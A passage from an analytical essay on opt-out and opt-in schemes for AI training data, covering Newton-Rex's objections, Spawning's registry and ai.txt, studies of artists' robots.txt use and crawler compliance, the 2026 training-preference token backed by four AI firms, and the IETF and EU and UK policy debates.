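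The AudioSparx deal is also an awkward example for Newton-Rex, since he led the team that built Stable Audio. Fairly Trained's *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?* leaves open whether an opt-out is enough when a library licenses its members' work. His objection to opt-outs is therefore clearest where there is no licence.

The Cloudflare figures don't establish ignorance either. AI crawlers visited 63% of the top 100 sites but only 39% of the top million, so smaller sites had somewhat less reason to block them. This explains only part of the difference in blocking rates, because visits fell by about two fifths between the two groups and blocking fell by four fifths. Ignorance is a poor explanation for the 84% of the top 100 that did not block AI crawlers, since the busiest sites presumably employ people who understand robots.txt. Some may have wanted to appear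 in AI search results. Many big sites also host other people's work, so their choices are weak evidence of what the creators wanted.

The effort of opting out is another explanation, as Newton-Rex's career illustrates. He has put music and writing on about a dozen platforms, and other people have recorded and shared his compositions. He knows about opt-outs and wants to use them, but says opting out all his music is "all but impossible".

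None of this evidence shows whether owners did nothing because they didn't know about the opt-out or because they lacked the time to use it. A better test would ask people who had definitely received an offer why they did nothing. But Newton-Rex does not need to settle this, because neither reason amounts to agreement. Defenders of opt-out would need to show that most silent owners are willing or do not care, and the poll makes indifference unlikely, at least among musicians.

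The 25.4% figure for CC3M counts links, while Cloudflare counted websites. A single stock agency can opt out millions of pictures, so the share of opted-out links can be high even if very few individuals take part. Newton-Rex thought small owners were the most likely to miss the chance to opt out. He cited the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits training data, which found restrictions on 25% of the data from the highest-quality sources in some training sets but only 5% of the data overall.

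In *Generative AI opt-outs are unfair and unworkable*, an op-ed based on the paper, Newton-Rex accepts that opt-outs can be reasonable where silence does no harm, or where people get a clear chance to refuse, as with the unsubscribe link in a marketing email. He thinks AI training meets neither condition, because the model may compete with the artist and nobody has to show the artist an opt-out form. The second problem is easier to fix, since a platform can ask each member directly before it supplies any work, though this would not reach people whose work somebody else had posted.

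### Models that already exist

Like Ortiz, Newton-Rex objected that opt-outs come too late for existing models. His example was GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, came out in March 2023 and was still available in November 2024. If an artist had opted out in September 2022, the opt-out would still have had no effect on that model more than two years later.

Some of the influence also passes to newer models through synthetic data, which is material generated by other AI models and increasingly used for training. According to Newton-Rex, no opt-out scheme had required a company to discard synthetic data made by models trained on opted-out works. He calls this "copyright laundering". PD12M's captions are a mild example, since they describe public domain pictures but come from a model trained partly on copyrighted material.

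A new opt-in law would not repair past training, such as GPT-4's, unless it also ordered retraining or compensation. Its advantage is that developers could not use the work of undecided owners in the next training run.

Newton-Rex also argued that introducing an opt-out implicitly excuses earlier copying. This is doubtful as a legal claim, since Ortiz and other artists sued Stability AI even though it had offered an opt-out. It is more convincing as a political warning, because a company can point to its opt-out when critics ask about the models it already sells.

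### Spawning's tools against the ten objections

No direct exchange between Newton-Rex and either Meyer or Dryhurst has surfaced, and the op-ed does not mention Spawning. The replies in this table are reconstructed from company posts and from how the tools worked in 2024.

| Newton-Rex's objection | What Spawning could reply | Does the objection survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies sit on other people's sites | Artists can register the copies they find | Yes, and Spawning conceded the main point |
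| Smart glasses bypass web addresses and metadata | Nothing | Yes |
| Most people do not know they can opt out | Partner platforms can opt out members in bulk | Yes, for anyone outside those platforms |
| Refusing training can mean losing search traffic | Its signals apply to AI training only | Mostly no, if search companies treat the two separately |
| New crawlers keep appearing | One refusal covers every developer who checks | No, for owners who refuse everyone |
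| Opting out takes too much work | Owners can register a whole domain at once | Partly, because copies elsewhere need separate entries |
| Deadlines rush people | Developers check again at each new download | Partly, because a late objection misses the current model |
| People hesitate because they do not understand the consequences | They can change their minds later | Yes, because their work stays available meanwhile |
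| Small owners are the likeliest to miss out | Individuals can use the same registry as large companies | Yes |
| Existing models and synthetic data remain in use | Opt-outs apply to future downloads | Yes |

Spawning's strongest reply concerns new crawlers. Newton-Rex wrote that the problem has no solution under an opt-out offering "any control greater than simply opting out of all generative AI training", which leaves room for a blanket refusal like the one the Do Not Train Registry provides. An owner who wants to permit one developer and refuse another would still need something more detailed. All of Spawning's replies also assume that developers check the registry, which few had promised to do.

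Newton-Rex and Meyer were closer on principle than they appear in the table. Meyer said he did not want to make commercial images with models that compete with people who were in the training data "against their will". The two men disagreed more about whether opt-outs were worth having in the meantime. Newton-Rex regarded opt-out as "the desired outcome for AI companies", and a working registry could make it easier for governments to adopt an opt-out system. Spawning did not present opt-outs as merely a stopgap in the EU, where it had argued in early 2024 that they were the way forward.

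Both organisations had interests in the outcome. Spawning had venture investors and planned to earn money from Source.Plus, and its registry would be most valuable where the law required developers to check for objections. Fairly Trained would gain if customers or governments insisted on licensed data. It charged larger companies $500 to apply and $6,000 a year, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), and smaller ones as little as $500 a year.

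These interests are a reason to ask how outsiders can check each organisation's claims, though they do not weaken either side's arguments. In Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, Newton-Rex described much of the certification as "trust-based". Developers answer written questions about their data and procedures, and Fairly Trained does not inspect their systems. Spawning lets anyone search the individual images in PD12M, but confirming a single licence can take as much research as Weinberg's library photograph did.

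## How far creators used opt-out signals and developers obeyed them, 2025 to 2026

Meyer's prediction that developers would adopt a voluntary signal came partly true. On October 30, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed a shared way for websites to refuse AI training, much as Meyer had urged in 2023. They chose a new entry in robots.txt rather than one of Spawning's tools, which had few visible users by then. Few artists could use robots.txt, though. The companies also made their promises after the EU had begun asking developers to obey such signals, so they may not have acted out of goodwill.

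### Spawning's tools in 2026

The Do Not Train Registry's public site was under maintenance in April 2026, according to *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, an entry in the datalicenses.pages.dev catalogue. The latest update listed there was in September 2025, when Spawning added a feature called Face Reveal to Have I Been Trained. Artists presumably could not add works through the site during the maintenance, but developers may still have been able to query the registry through its API.

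Hardly any news publishers use ai.txt. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, checks the websites of about 500 publishers. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* reports ai.txt files on three of these sites, while 38.1% of the sites block OpenAI's GPTBot through robots.txt. In July 2026 another IPTC page listed four sites with ai.txt: two Danish newspapers, the Rio Times and Benin Web TV. Spawning designed ai.txt mainly for images and other media, so artists' sites might use it more. But WordPress warns that nobody has tested Spawning's ai.txt plugin with its last three major releases.

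The evidence that Stability AI kept its promise for Stable Diffusion 3 is still Spawning's own report from early 2024. An artist couldn't confirm it without a list of the images Stability AI trained on. No public statement by Meyer from 2025 or 2026 has surfaced, so it is unclear whether he sees the new robots.txt entry as a success or a rival.

### What artists knew and what they could change

For *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), Liu, Luo and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, most of whom earned money from it. Fifty-nine percent had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, three quarters of that group said they would probably use it, although 77% doubted that AI companies would obey it.

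The true level of awareness may be lower, because the sample probably overrepresents artists who are worried and well informed. The researchers recruited through artists' professional networks, with help from Karla Ortiz, and 83% of respondents had already done something to protect themselves from AI. Most of those used Glaze, a program that two of the researchers had helped create, which alters pictures to make a style harder to imitate.

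The survey suggests that a lack of skill and control held artists back, as well as the ignorance that Newton-Rex had blamed. Of the 38 respondents who had their own websites and already knew about robots.txt, 27 had not used it, most often because they did not know how. Nine of the 38 had no control over the file. These numbers are small, but the researchers found the same obstacle when they looked at 1,182 artists' websites listed by two US associations.

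More than three quarters of those sites ran on one of eight hosting services. Only the paid version of Wix let artists edit robots.txt directly, and none of its customers in the sample had done so. Squarespace offered a one-click setting to refuse AI crawlers, and 49 of 293 artists, or 17%, had turned it on. Liu and colleagues contrasted this with the three quarters of survey respondents who had said they would use robots.txt. The comparison is a little unfair, because those respondents had just read an explanation, while a Squarespace customer may never have opened the relevant settings page.

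The host's default setting made much more difference. Every Carbonmade site in the sample disallowed GPTBot because Carbonmade had set robots.txt that way for all its customers. ArtStation, which hosted a fifth of the sites, did not disallow AI crawlers in robots.txt, but it did present automated visitors with a challenge similar to a CAPTCHA.

Big publishers had more control than an illustrator on ArtStation, who has no comparable way to turn a refusal into a contract. Publishers could refuse first and then negotiate a license. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot, and many of them belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI.

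Novelists can object to AI training without controlling a website, by putting a statement on the copyright page. In *Don't train your model on my novel*, Brown, Lamb and Byl found that a sizeable minority of recent books forbid AI training this way. The statements appear across many genres, in both self-published and traditionally published books. Brown and colleagues thought the statements probably lacked legal force but showed how much authors cared. Unlike a rule on the author's website, a notice in the book stays with complete copies of the text, though a developer's software would have to look for it.

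### Which crawlers obeyed

To test whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt, Liu and colleagues set up two small websites with text and pictures. One site's robots.txt file banned all crawlers, and the other's banned each AI crawler by name. The researchers recorded every visit for six months, from September 2024 to March 2025.

Nine AI crawlers visited without prompting from the researchers. Seven obeyed the file, including crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Apple and Amazon. ByteDance's Bytespider read the file but did not obey it. The ninth, which fetches pages for ChatGPT users, visited once without reading the file, but obeyed it when the researchers tested the crawler directly.

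Smaller operators did much worse. The researchers also tested 23 outside services that fetch web pages for apps built on ChatGPT. Only one reliably read and obeyed robots.txt, and 20 never requested it. These services fetch pages to answer users' questions, so their behaviour is weak evidence about training, but it does suggest that whether a crawler obeys robots.txt depends on who runs it.

Most of the large companies' crawlers obeyed, as Dryhurst had bet in 2022 that they would. But the experiment could identify only crawlers that announced themselves or used known network addresses, so it would have missed a scraper posing as an ordinary browser. It also did not test whether anyone checked Spawning's registry or ai.txt.

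### The token that four companies promised to read

Website owners who wanted to refuse all AI crawlers still had to keep long lists of them. Of the 194 publishers in the IPTC's sample that blocked OpenAI's GPTBot, 14% did not block Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Some may have wanted to treat the two companies differently, but others had probably not updated their files. In March 2026 the IPTC was recommending thirteen techniques for opting out, three years after Meyer complained about competing schemes.

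Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, proposed a simpler method in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. A normal robots.txt rule names a crawler and then lists the parts of the site it may not visit. Kelley replaces the crawler's name with a "policy token" that stands for a purpose, AI training, so one rule applies to every participating company. Because the rest of the format stays the same, an owner can refuse training on a portfolio while allowing it on a blog, and many existing crawlers could read the rule with little change.

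The companies' promises differ in timing and scope. Owen (2026), citing The Verge, reports in *What the new AI scraping opt-out means for your content* that only Anthropic honoured the token at launch. Google and Microsoft planned to follow in 2027. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary and gives no date more specific than "the coming months". Nobody outside the companies can enforce the promises, a weakness Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in the headline *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*.

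Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Google will also apply the token to grounding, in which the Gemini chatbot looks up web pages to support an answer. An owner who wants to refuse training but still appear among Gemini's sources therefore cannot use the token at Google. Microsoft currently treats two older page settings, NoArchive and NoCache, as objections to AI use, but will stop doing so on March 1, 2027. Owners who relied on them will have to object again using the token. Ortiz asked in 2023 what happens to people who miss a deadline, and this one could affect even owners who have already objected.

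The token saves site owners from having to name every crawler, but like other robots.txt rules it can fail to cover copies on other sites and downloads from old lists of links. Artists whose hosts control robots.txt cannot add the token themselves. If Squarespace, Wix and ArtStation added the token by default, they could protect far more artists than a publicity campaign would.

### Signals for licences and likenesses

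Other groups tried to let websites express more than a refusal. Really Simple Licensing, which launched in September 2025, lets a website link from robots.txt to a file of licence terms, including payment. The IPTC found it on two of about 500 publishers' sites. Content Signals, a simpler scheme from the web company Cloudflare, lets a website say yes or no in robots.txt to search, AI training and use as input to AI answers. The IPTC warned in its guidance that one of these two privately developed schemes could become the default if no formal standard emerged.

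The Human Consent Standard builds on Really Simple Licensing but is meant for individuals as well as websites. The non-profit RSL Media, which includes the actor Cate Blanchett, organised it. Venable says it lets anyone declare whether AI systems may use their creative works, voice, likeness or characters. heise's *Hollywood heavyweights support new rights standard for AI systems* compares the choices to a traffic light, with use permitted, permitted on conditions, or prohibited. The specification was public but unfinished at the launch in May 2026.

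RSL Media (2026) also promised a free public registry. According to Computer Weekly's *Free utility tool stipulates how AI uses human name, image, likeness*, it developed the registry with Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament. This is close to Meyer's idea of registering once for every developer, with permissions recorded alongside refusals. RSL Media's advertised backers were actors, directors, a talent agency and a musicians' group. A famous actor's support may attract registrations, but the registry won't protect anyone until developers consult it.

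| Signal | What it states | Where developers read it | AI developers known to have promised to obey it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really Simple Licensing | Licence terms for a website's content | A file linked from robots.txt | None |
| Human Consent Standard | Whether AI may use a person's work or identity, and on what terms | A public registry | None |
| Draft standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force | Preferences about defined uses, such as AI training | robots.txt and other technical channels | None, since the text is unfinished |
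| Policy token | No AI training on the chosen pages | robots.txt | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI |

### The dispute at the Internet Engineering Task Force

The token has no official status. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, points out that anyone can submit such a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which receives more than 1,000 each year. Since early 2025, an IETF working group called AI Preferences has been writing its own standard in two parts. One defines the uses an owner can allow or refuse, and the other specifies how to write those preferences in robots.txt. Cooper thinks the token might become the standard in practice anyway, because the four companies are so large.

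The working group has nearly agreed on what counts as AI training, but it has struggled with uses after training, such as a chatbot fetching an article and summarising it for a user. A publisher can lose a reader this way even if no model trains on the article. Open Future (2026) describes two "irreconcilable" positions on a broad category for such uses. The editors kept the category in the draft and renamed it "ai-use".

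A later attempt to settle the text failed. According to IETF meeting notes, the chairs then cut the contentious terms to finish a smaller standard. *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the August 2026 draft, still carries a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus. Both editors had written about the weaknesses of opt-outs in 2024. The group's task excludes enforcement, so even a finished standard would only communicate an owner's wishes to developers.

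Cooper regretted that the token has no matching entry for search, since Google and Microsoft run almost the entire web search market and could have let owners declare "search: yes; AI training: no". The omission matters more to a newspaper that depends on search visitors than to an illustrator who mainly wants to stay out of training data.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, objects to such standards altogether. Its lawyer Tori Noble argued in *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF* (2026) that automated access supports journalism, research, web archives and tools for disabled people, and that website owners could forbid these uses along with commercial training if preference signals become legally binding in some countries. Noble also opposed a separate IETF project that would let crawlers prove their identity cryptographically, because sites could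 then admit only crawlers whose operators pay.

Archives are already losing access to sites, with about one in ten publishers in the IPTC's sample blocking the Internet Archive's crawlers. Those publishers blocked crawlers by name. A signal limited to AI training could make such blocking less common, because a site could refuse training and still admit an archive. Noble's objection is stronger against the broad "ai-use" category, which could apply to a blind reader's AI assistant or a researcher's search tool.

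AI developers can also get data from archives. Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes copies of much of the web, was the most frequently blocked operator in the IPTC's sample, at 41.3%. In September 2025 Common Crawl (2025) published every legal opt-out request it had received, partly because many users of its data did not know about them. It later marked the post obsolete. Such a list lets developers respect an objection made after the crawl, but they have to check the list and remove the pages themselves.

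### What the law added

The EU gave large developers a reason to agree on a signal. Companies that sign its general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act, commit to respecting machine-readable objections. Cooper says most of the largest American and European model companies have signed, and that work on the code helped prompt the IETF's effort. The final code, published in July 2025, names robots.txt and covers other methods if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are technically workable, widely used and generally agreed among the parties. Spawning would struggle to show that ai.txt qualifies, since fewer than 1% of the news sites in the IPTC's sample had it.

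The four companies went further than the code required by agreeing on one token and offering it outside Europe too. But they already had to deal with European objections, and a single token is easier for them to process than thirteen different signals, so these steps don't clearly prove Meyer right about voluntary adoption.

The UK government proposed an opt-out rule in December 2024. In protest, Newton-Rex organised *Is This What We Want?*, an album of recordings of empty studios that more than 1,000 musicians released in February 2025. That April he debated opt-outs with Andrew Gass, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, at the World Intellectual Property Organization (PYMNTS, *Opt-Out Flops Out At WIPO Meeting on AI and IP*, 2025). In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option, but it did not replace the proposal with a new opt-in law. Newton-Rex was one of many campaigners,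 so the government's retreat cannot be credited to him alone.

### Would scrapers ignore an opt-in rule too?

The practical argument for opt-out is that an imperfect signal some developers obey is better than an opt-in rule that scrapers ignore. Critics answer that the same scrapers ignore opt-outs. Bytespider's behavior supports the critics, since the crawler read a clear refusal and kept scraping. Neither rule would stop such a scraper without a court or a technical barrier.

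A developer that obeys the rule would leave out more artists' work under opt-in than under opt-out. Suppose 17 of 100 artists opt out, the same share that pressed Squarespace's button, and seven of ten developers respect their choice. That gives 119 cases in which a developer leaves out an artist's work. Under an opt-in rule, each obedient developer would leave out all 100 artists until they agreed, so two obedient developers would produce 200 cases. If 75 of the artists objected to training and the other 25 gave permission, two developers would still produce 150.

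Defenders of opt-out can reply that developers obey opt-outs because doing so removes little of their training data. Spawning's early opt-outs covered only a small share of Stable Diffusion's training images, whereas an opt-in rule would initially have removed nearly everything still under copyright. Companies would fight such a rule much harder, and some might move their training to countries without one. We therefore cannot infer from the seven crawlers that obeyed robots.txt how many developers would obey an opt-in rule. But artists in this example would be better off with opt-out only if almost no developers obeyed the opt-in rule.
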